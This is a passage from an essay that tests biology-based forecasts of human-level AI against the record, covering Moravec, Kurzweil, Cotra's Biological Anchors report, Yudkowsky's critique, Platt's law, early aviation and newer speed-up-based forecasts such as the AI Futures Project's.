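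In the dialogue, the OpenPhil character protests that the model fits the past very well, but Yudkowsky leaves out the character's explanation, writing only that he can't predict it.

Cotra's report distinguishes steady improvement, which is the subject of the Hernandez and Brown study, from breakthroughs that make an impossible training run feasible. A defender could answer that deep learning was a breakthrough, so the yearly discount was never meant to cover the change from 2006 to AlphaGo.

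A defender could also point out that Hernandez and Brown measured how much less computation new methods need to do an old task, whereas Yudkowsky asks how much more computation old methods would need to do a new one. EfficientNet, the best network in the study, could match AlexNet with 44 times less computation, but this doesn't mean that AlexNet could have matched EfficientNet with 44 times more, or with any amount.

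This answer defends the study but raises a problem for Cotra's forecast. Cotra starts with the computation that the methods of 2020 would need to do something no AI had yet done, which is the kind of number Yudkowsky asks about. She then reduces it at a rate taken from studies of old tasks. If human-level AI was as far beyond the methods of 2020 as professional Go was beyond those of 2006, her starting number doesn't exist.

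Yudkowsky also expected developers to abandon the route Cotra described long before they could afford it. He thought they would choose whichever method was cheapest and available soonest, as buyers do with products. His example was the mixture of experts, a network that developers can train in smaller pieces. He doubted that this technique would succeed, but said that even a modest change of that kind could upset Cotra's calculation if it saved much more than half the computation in two years. Developers have since used mixtures of experts in many leading models. The technique is a new way of using computation, as he predicted, but developers can still express its benefit as a saving in FLOP, as Cotra assumed.

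Alexander replies to the backtest that most progress since 2020 can be described as a multiple of computation. He had understood Yudkowsky to be predicting a change that could not be described this way, comparable to the invention of the aeroplane. The closest candidate is the extra computation that models have done while answering since 2024. Cotra's model left this out because it measured only training, but Alexander thinks the effect was too small to explain her error.

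Yudkowsky anticipated part of this reply in 2021, when he wrote that someone looking back from 2040 would surely say everything since 2020 had happened on trend, but that nobody could know beforehand which trend this person would choose. His warning partly applies here, because Alexander's 10.7 comes from data collected after the forecast. But Cotra chose effective compute in advance as the quantity to watch. That measure turned out to be usable, although the rate she predicted was wrong.

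Six years at the measured rate cover about half of the twelve orders of magnitude between GPT-3 and Alexander's figure for human-level AI. A steady rate has fit that half fairly well. The forecast assumes that the same rate will hold for the other half, but a researcher in 2006 who extrapolated from the steady progress of that time would not have foreseen how programs came to play Go at a professional level ten years later.

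## Checking the method against past forecasts

Forecasters have used biological quantities to predict when AI would arrive for almost forty years, and some of the predicted dates have passed. Yudkowsky considers the record conclusive and subtitled his dialogue "The Trick That Never Works". Moravec and Kurzweil each predicted both when hardware would match the brain and when machines would match people, so testing Yudkowsky's claim requires assessing the two kinds of forecast separately.

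| Forecaster and year | Biological quantity | Forecast | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moravec, 1988 | 10^13 operations per second for a brain, scaled up from the retina | Hardware: a $10 million machine of that speed before 2010, a $1,000 one by 2030 | Both came early |
| Moravec, 1988 | The same | AI: human equivalence in about 40 years, so 2028 (about 2010 as Yudkowsky reads him) | Open, or wrong on Yudkowsky's reading |
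| Moravec, 1998 | 10^14 instructions per second for a brain | Hardware: cheap machines of that speed in the 2020s | Roughly right |
| Yudkowsky, 1999 | The computation of one brain | AI: a self-improving AI in 2020 | Wrong |
| Kurzweil, 2001 | 2 × 10^16 operations per second for a brain | Hardware: a $1,000 computer of that speed in 2023 | Short by a factor of about 100 |
| Kurzweil, 2005 | 10^16 calculations per second for a brain | AI: passing for human in conversation by the end of the 2020s | Open |
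| Unnamed, about 2006 | 10^43 operations over evolutionary history | AI: not "any time soon" | No date to check |
| Cotra, 2020 | Weighted average of brain, genome and evolution estimates | AI: 50% chance by 2052 | Open, but probably too late |
| Cotra, 2022 | Revision of her 2020 forecast | AI: about 2040 | Open |

### Hardware that arrived and AI that didn't

In Yudkowsky's dialogue *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, Moravec predicts human-level AI for about 2010. Moravec's 1988 book, *Mind Children*, doesn't clearly make that prediction. Readers who checked the book quoted the relevant passages in the comments on the dialogue. Moravec expected a $10 million supercomputer to perform 10 trillion operations per second "before 2010". For machines as intelligent as people, he wrote "Human equivalence in 40 years", which means 2028. One commenter summarised the forecast as large effects from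 AI between 2010 and 2030, with wide error bars. If that is right, it is too early to call the forecast a failure, though it is the most famous example of one in this literature.

Another reader pointed to Moravec's 1998 article, in which he treats cheap hardware as something researchers need before the real work can start and doesn't say how long that work will take. Yudkowsky replied that by 1998 Moravec had seen ten more years pass and may have revised an argument that was starting to look bad. That is a fair warning about the article, but the 40-year figure comes from the 1988 book.

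Moravec's hardware forecast did well. Yudkowsky says Moravec "just about nailed" it and gives 2008 as the year the hardware actually arrived. A machine within Moravec's budget existed even earlier, in 2003, when Virginia Tech connected 1,100 Apple desktop computers into a cluster that performed just over 10^13 FLOP/s and cost about $5 million. By 2020, a graphics card costing less than $1,000 could match that speed. Yet nobody in 2003 could have made the cluster think, and more than twenty years later people still disagree about how close machines are to matching humans. This is the best evidence in the record for Yudkowsky's view that having a brain's worth of hardware is a poor guide to when AI will follow.

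Kurzweil, by contrast, was wrong about the price of hardware, but his date for AI has not yet been proved wrong. In 2023, 2 × 10^16 operations per second took about 20 H100s, which cost over $20,000 each. Consumer graphics cards were better value, but $1,000 worth of them still fell short of that speed by a factor of about 100. His forecast about conversation seems to have held up better, since language models can already pass for human in short text exchanges, though he had a more demanding test in mind.

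Kurzweil also extended his hardware trend far beyond human-level AI. He expected a $1,000 computer in 2049 to have ten billion times the power of a brain, which requires computing power per dollar to double about every nine and a half months for 26 years. At a talk in about 2004, Yudkowsky asked him why the trend would continue at the same pace once AIs that thought thousands of times faster than people were doing the research. Kurzweil replied that the faster research was what would keep the trend on track. Yudkowsky thought this got cause and effect backwards, because human researchers produce the trend and replacing them with something much faster should change it.

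### An argument that put AI too far away

Moravec and Kurzweil are usually accused of optimism, but biological comparisons can also make forecasts too pessimistic. The dialogue includes a character from around 2006, called Somebody on the Internet, who adds up all the computation done by brains before modern humans, gets 10^43 operations, and concludes that AI is a long way off.

Yudkowsky doesn't name the person or link to the argument, and he says he has forgotten the exact figure. The documented calculations came later and had different purposes. Shulman and Bostrom used theirs in 2012 to examine whether evolution shows that AI is feasible, and Cotra gave hers a weight of only 10%. Karnofsky suspects that the original person may have meant the number as a soft upper bound. The case is therefore weak evidence about forecasting, but it is still a useful example of a bad inference, because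 the conclusion follows only if nobody finds a method that needs less computation than repeating evolution, and researchers were already looking for one.

This kind of error is harder to notice because a late date can seem cautious. Humbali, the character who keeps urging Yudkowsky to be humbler, says that anyone unsure of their own views should spread their probability more widely and so move their median later. Yudkowsky asks him to consider a forecaster whose median is 50,000 years away. Her distribution is extremely wide, but it gives AI only about a 1% chance of arriving in the next thousand years. Humbali concedes that this is overconfident. Being very unsure when AI will arrive doesn't justify ruling out either the next decade or the next century.

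### Platt's law

Yudkowsky has a simpler explanation for many of the dates, which is Platt's law, the writer Charles Platt's observation that people who forecast human-level AI tend to put it thirty years away, whenever they are asked. The novelist and mathematician Vernor Vinge cited the observation in a 1993 speech in which he also predicted superhuman intelligence "within thirty years". Yudkowsky guesses that Vinge chose the number as a joke at his own expense, since elsewhere in the speech he said he would be surprised if it happened before 2005 or after 2030. Cotra's 2020 report, with a median in the early 2050s, fits Platt's law almost perfectly. Yudkowsky suggests that the model had enough adjustable assumptions for Cotra to arrive unintentionally at a date that felt reasonable.

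The researcher Matthew Barnett tested Platt's law by drawing its line on a chart of past predictions that AI Impacts had collected. He judged it "pretty much empirically validated", at least for a half-serious law. Karnofsky disagreed. He expected a line fitted to the data to differ considerably from Platt's, and to imply that a report written in 2020 should have given a date more than 30 years away.

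Barnett then fitted the line, and the result supported Karnofsky's view. But a few predictions of very distant dates can shift an ordinary fitted line substantially, so he refitted it without any prediction later than 2100. The new line was much closer to the one Platt's law predicts, and the median prediction was 25 years ahead. Barnett called this cut-off arbitrary, and it favours the law because it removes only forecasts that were too far ahead to fit it. The data support the looser claim that people have usually put AI a few decades away.

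The forecasts discussed here give the same impression. Moravec forecast 40 years ahead, Vinge 30, Yudkowsky 21, Kurzweil 24 and Cotra 32. These intervals average 29 years, but the longest is nearly twice the shortest.

Even a perfect fit with Platt's law wouldn't show that Cotra's method was wrong, since a good method might happen to give 2050 when someone first uses it in 2020. In later forecasts, the date would recede by a year every year if Platt's law were driving it, but would stay where it was if the method were measuring something stable. Cotra's date moved twelve years closer between 2020 and 2022, which fits neither explanation.

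There is better evidence that the users' judgement affects the result. Karnofsky knows several people who came to expect AI within 15 years after reading Cotra's report, while his own median was about 40 years. Another person replaced each assumption in her spreadsheet with his own and got a median of about 2030. A critic asked him why he didn't admit that he had started with an intuition and looked for numbers to match, since the same model could give 2030 or 2050. He replied that working through the model had changed his intuition. Both can happen, and someone who sees only the final date can't tell which did.

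### Whether Moravec did well for 1988

Karnofsky defends Moravec's forecast even on its least favorable reading. He judges it against what most people believed in 1988, that human-level AI was nowhere near and not worth thinking about, rather than by whether AI arrived between 2010 and 2020. Moravec was predicting, decades ahead, a technology that had no agreed design and would far exceed anything in existence. Karnofsky expects transformative AI around 2060, and he finds Moravec's dates impressive by that standard. He adds that they should impress Yudkowsky more, because Yudkowsky seems to expect AI sooner.

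When *Mind Children* was published in 1988, a forecast of 2010 allowed 22 years for AI to arrive. If AI arrives in 2030, it will have taken 42 years, about twice as long. If it arrives in 2060, it will have taken more than three times as long. Even so, an adviser who told a government in 1988 to start preparing within a generation would have been more useful than one who told it to ignore the subject.

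The defence has two weaknesses. First, AI hasn't arrived yet, so Karnofsky can only judge Moravec's forecast against Yudkowsky's and his own. If AI turns out to be a century away, his praise will have been mistaken. Second, a forecaster can reach a good date by bad reasoning. Moravec's date would be just as good if he had picked it at random, so its accuracy is only weak evidence for his method of counting operations in the retina.

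Another commenter on the dialogue thought Yudkowsky hadn't justified the "never works" in his subtitle. The commenter argued that showing a method doesn't work requires comparing it with other available methods, and that forecasts based on the brain seemed to have done fairly well against the alternatives. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, answered that a criticism can be sound even if the critic has no complete replacement to offer. He is right about criticism of the reasoning, but "never works" is a claim about results, so the method should also be compared with forecasts that ignored biology, some of which were wrong too. For example, the AI pioneer Herbert Simon wrote in 1965, without relying on a count of synapses, that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a person can do.

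### The dispute over Biological Anchors in 2026

Cotra's forecast is the most carefully documented in the table. In 2026, Alexander's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* started an argument about the forecast and what it means for a method to fail. He accepts that a date in the 2050s no longer seems plausible, since most current forecasts run from the late 2020s to the 2040s. But he thinks the structure of the model is still sound, and he blames the late date mostly on one number, the rate of algorithmic progress. He finds it encouraging that someone who had got that number right in 2020 would have produced a forecast that looked prophetic in 2026.

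A reply on LessWrong rejected this. Its author thinks that Cotra's inputs had no reliable connection to what she wanted to predict, so it doesn't help to say that only one of them was wrong. He compares her method with a Fermi estimate, in which someone multiplies several rough guesses and relies on the errors partly cancelling out. If each of five guesses is typically wrong by a factor of two, the product will typically be wrong by a factor of only about 4.7. He estimated the number of car dealerships in the United States this way and got 6,000, while he gives the true figure as 60,000. Being off by a factor of ten is tolerable in a rough guess. But if one of the guesses has nothing to do with the answer, there is no limit to how wrong the product can be.

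He argues that averaging several anchors doesn't solve this. Averaging reduces noise when someone measures the same thing in several ways, but Cotra's anchors were rival ideas about what AI might require. Averaging those helps only if they came from a sensible process, and the nematodes made him doubt that they did. He imagines an economist who forecasts growth of 2.5%, with a 10% chance that the Second Coming ends all economic activity and a 10% chance that aliens arrive and multiply output 100,000 times. A prime minister would look for a new economist even after hearing that the two extremes cancel out.

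The comparison is unkind but partly fair, because an absurd input is a reason to doubt the judgement of whoever chose it. The absurd input doesn't show that the middle estimate is absurd too. Cotra based her figures for a brain-sized network on neuroscience and experience with artificial networks, and those figures don't depend on nematodes.

The comparison with Fermi estimates is also misleading because her error compounds. Her rate of algorithmic progress was too low by a factor of about 2.3 in any one year, which a Fermi estimate can absorb, but over ten years the error grows to a factor of more than 4,000. Errors in growth rates don't cancel out like errors in separate quantities, so a model with reasonable inputs can still give a very bad date.

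The two sides also disagree about the importance of the extra computation that models have used since 2024 while answering. Alexander considers it a minor factor, but the LessWrong author sees it as the kind of development Yudkowsky had warned about. By his estimate, GPT-5 took at most about ten times as much training compute as GPT-4, whereas each earlier generation had taken about a hundred times as much as the one before, so something other than training must have made up the difference. A commenter defending Cotra agreed that the change had given developers about two years of progress almost free. He thought these gains couldn't continue, because long answers soon cost more than hiring a person, and he saw much more room for growth in training.

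Another commenter questioned whether Cotra should have published a date at all. In 2015 his employer wanted him to estimate the market for carbon-fibre car parts in 2025. Different reasonable assumptions gave answers that varied by more than a factor of 1,000. He persuaded his bosses to leave the number out, and instead wrote a guide to what might happen and how to respond. Cotra's range was far wider than his, yet readers still remembered "2050". In the dialogue, Yudkowsky predicts this effect, saying that a long report full of alternative calculations and admissions of uncertainty will make readers trust its central figure more.

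It is too early to conclude, as the LessWrong author does, that Cotra was wrong and Yudkowsky was right, because her forecast was a set of probabilities and human-level AI hasn't arrived. She gave it a 10% chance of arriving by 2031. If it does, a forecaster who had said 50% will deserve five times as much credit. That would be a real difference, but events that competent forecasters give a 10% chance still happen regularly.

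### Yudkowsky's own record

Yudkowsky has been making forecasts nearly as long as the people he criticises. In 1999, at 19, he wrote that 2020 was the most realistic date for a "seed AI", one that improves itself until it far exceeds people. He also expected a war fought with nanotechnology before 2015. Neither happened by those dates. He brings up the first forecast in the dialogue, after Luke Muehlhauser read a draft and told him he should. He doesn't defend it, but he objects to people who use their own youthful mistakes to argue that nobody else can do better.

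He also admits an error in the opposite direction. In a long-running debate with the economist Robin Hanson, he had argued that AI designs would generalise and improve with scale without experts having to adapt them to each field. AlphaGo, GPT-2 and GPT-3 then did better than he expected. He says he had meant his claims as lower limits on performance and had half forgotten this.

His most specific prediction in the dialogue is that a brain-sized version of the GPT design would probably level off not far beyond GPT-3. That exact prediction is probably untested, since Cotra's network had 300 trillion parameters and developers have changed their training methods. But he used it to argue that the approach would soon stop producing improvements, and he looks wrong about that, since performance has kept improving with scale. Part of the gain comes from newer training methods and longer answers,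 so the evidence against him isn't conclusive.

Yudkowsky did better on the overall direction. He declined to name a median year, saying that putting a number on his intuition might make it worse, but he acknowledged that his behaviour implied a date well before 2050. Alexander credits him with a sound argument for expecting an earlier date than Cotra's, which was that either deep learning would succeed quickly or researchers would get impatient and find something better before the 2050s. So far the first seems to be happening, although Yudkowsky had thought the second more likely.

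Yudkowsky deserves some credit for getting the direction right, but less than a forecaster who had named a date. "Well before 2050" covers nearly thirty years, and Karnofsky could only guess that he meant between 2025 and 2040. Yudkowsky says that anyone whose model can produce a date should be able to make bold predictions about the nearer future. His own near-term prediction about GPT is the weakest part of his record. He says he now moves his private estimates a little later because events have tended to take longer than he expects.

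### How much a few forecasts can show

Only two of the AI forecasts in the table gave dates that have passed, Yudkowsky's own and Moravec's, and Moravec's counts only if he meant 2010. A method that gave good dates half the time would still fail both times in one case out of four, so the record is much too thin to support the claim that the method "never works".

The forecasts aren't independent either. Moravec, Kurzweil and the young Yudkowsky all compared one brain with the same trend in the price of computing, so their forecasts share any error in that comparison. Four failures caused by the same error are hardly more informative than one. Cotra's report was partly an attempt to correct the comparison by counting the computation needed for training.

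When the character from 2006 protests that he has fixed Moravec's mistake, Yudkowsky agrees that past failures justify suspicion of a new argument but not automatic rejection. He objects that both arguments make the same mistake of assuming that evolution and engineers use computation in the same way. His objection depends on whether that diagnosis is right, not on how many earlier forecasts failed.

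Past forecasts have missed by different amounts and in both directions, so a forecaster can't correct the method by adding or subtracting a fixed number of years. Moravec was slightly pessimistic about hardware and Kurzweil was too optimistic by a factor of 100, although both were extending the same steady trend. Among the AI dates, Yudkowsky's 2020 was too early and Cotra's 2052 is probably too late.

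### Birds and engines

Human-level AI may be decades away, but early aviation is a completed test of the kind of comparison that AI forecasters make. Inventors could see that birds flew, measure what birds needed to fly, and follow the progress of engines.

Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster, used this history in a 2021 essay, *Birds, Brains, Planes, and AI*, to answer people who say that AI must be far off because the brain is so complex, mysterious and efficient. Birds are all of these things too. Their wings change shape in flight, their feathers and muscles still outperform anything engineers can make in some respects, and nobody fully understood them in 1900. Yet people built aeroplanes soon after engines became powerful enough for their weight. He thinks computation may play the same role for AI that engine power played for flight. If so, the brain's complexity, mystery and efficiency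 are poor reasons to expect AI to take a long time.

The first aeroplanes didn't copy the workings of a bird, which supports his main point. The history gives less support to the idea that the date of flight follows from the engine. In 1894 the inventor Hiram Maxim built a huge steam-driven machine with about 360 horsepower, which lifted off its guide rails and crashed. It had enough power, but Maxim didn't know how to control it. In December 1903 Samuel Langley, the head of the Smithsonian Institution, tested an aeroplane with an excellent 52-horsepower engine, and it fell into the Potomac. Nine days later the Wright brothers flew with a 12-horsepower engine.

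The Wrights succeeded with less than a quarter of Langley's power because they knew more. They started with measurements of curved wings by Otto Lilienthal, a German engineer who studied storks. When their gliders performed badly, they built a wind tunnel and took their own measurements, and they learned to steer by practising on gliders. Biology was useful to them as a source of knowledge about wings, but they could not have learned how to bank into a turn from a figure for the total power birds use.

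A forecaster who looked only at engines in 1894 would have expected flight immediately, nine years too early. That delay is short, which favours Kokotajlo over anyone who thought flight needed centuries. If Moravec's figure for the brain is right, the delay for AI is already longer, because computers passed that figure in 2003. Even if the true figure is a thousand times higher, the delay is about fifteen years, because supercomputers reached that speed in 2011. But if the relevant quantity is training compute, the delay may have barely begun.

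People close to the work were no better at predicting when it would succeed. Wilbur Wright later recalled telling his brother in 1901 that nobody would fly for fifty years. In *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, Yudkowsky argues that people correctly foresaw both aeroplanes and nuclear weapons, but two years beforehand some of them still thought the achievement was fifty years off, and others had been announcing it for decades. He therefore expects that even people who are paying attention will get no more than about two years' warning of AI.

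### What forecasters measure now

Kokotajlo used Cotra's model for some years, but without most of its biology. In the comments on Yudkowsky's dialogue, he said he ignored her six anchors and entered his own range for the computation required, which the anchors had influenced but didn't determine. He now leads the AI Futures Project, which wrote the scenario *AI 2027* and publishes regular forecasts. It focuses on a milestone it calls the Automated Coder, an AI so useful that a leading AI company would rather dismiss all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write code. In the project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo moved his median for this milestone from late 2029 to mid-2028.

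The AI Futures Project first based its forecast on METR's measurements of the length of task that AI can complete. It has since become less happy with this measure, because nobody knows what task length would correspond to an Automated Coder, or whether any finite length would, and small differences in how the trend bends lead to very different dates. In a 2026 update, it added two measures, the revenue of the leading AI company and the amount by which AI speeds up programmers. It gives the speed-up the most weight.

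The simplest version of this method takes three numbers. Programmers at AI companies work u times as fast with AI as without it, the excess over normal speed (u − 1) doubles every d months, and an Automated Coder corresponds to a speed-up of U. Then:

months until the milestone = d × log₂((U − 1) ÷ (u − 1))

Kokotajlo's central values are a present speed-up of 2, a doubling time of 5 months and a target of 20. The part of the speed-up above 1 has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or about 21 months. That puts the milestone in 2028.

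All three inputs describe AI systems and the people who use them, but they aren't easy to measure. A METR study found speed-ups of only 1.04 to 1.2, and METR thinks these are too low because programmers who found AI most useful were less willing to take part. When Anthropic surveyed its own staff in April 2026, the average reported speed-up was 4. The formula gives 44 months for a speed-up of 1.04 and 13 months for a speed-up of 4. Forecasters now use an uncertain measure of how much faster people work instead of an uncertain count of synapses, but they can repeat the new measurement in six months and see whether it has changed as expected.

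The three methods gave similar dates, and Kokotajlo takes this as a reason for slightly more confidence. But the agreement may be weaker evidence than it seems. The group admits that its members' existing views could have influenced their choice of inputs, and one member had seen the results of the simple speed-up model before settling on his inputs. All the group's dates also assume that only technical difficulty slows development.

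Other forecasters have made the same change. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* raises the probability that AI will fully automate AI research by the end of 2028 from around 15% to a little under 30%. The author bases much of this on the size of the software projects that AI can now complete when the result is easy to check, and warns that his guesses are unstable. Cotra, whose last widely quoted median is 2040, from her 2022 update, has also turned to shorter-range questions. In December 2024 she registered predictions for the end of 2025 on benchmark scores, levels of risk, company revenues and public interest in AI, and has since scored them in a post for Planned Obsolescence.

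None of the AI Futures Project's three measures is a biological quantity. Like Cotra, the group estimates how much effective compute the milestone requires and how fast that compute is growing. But it sets the requirement using programmers' speed, revenue and how long tasks take people, whereas she used brains, including human synapse counts, and worms. Forecasters may eventually stop relying on effective compute too, since the group calls the idea that one number for training compute determines ability "increasingly fraught".
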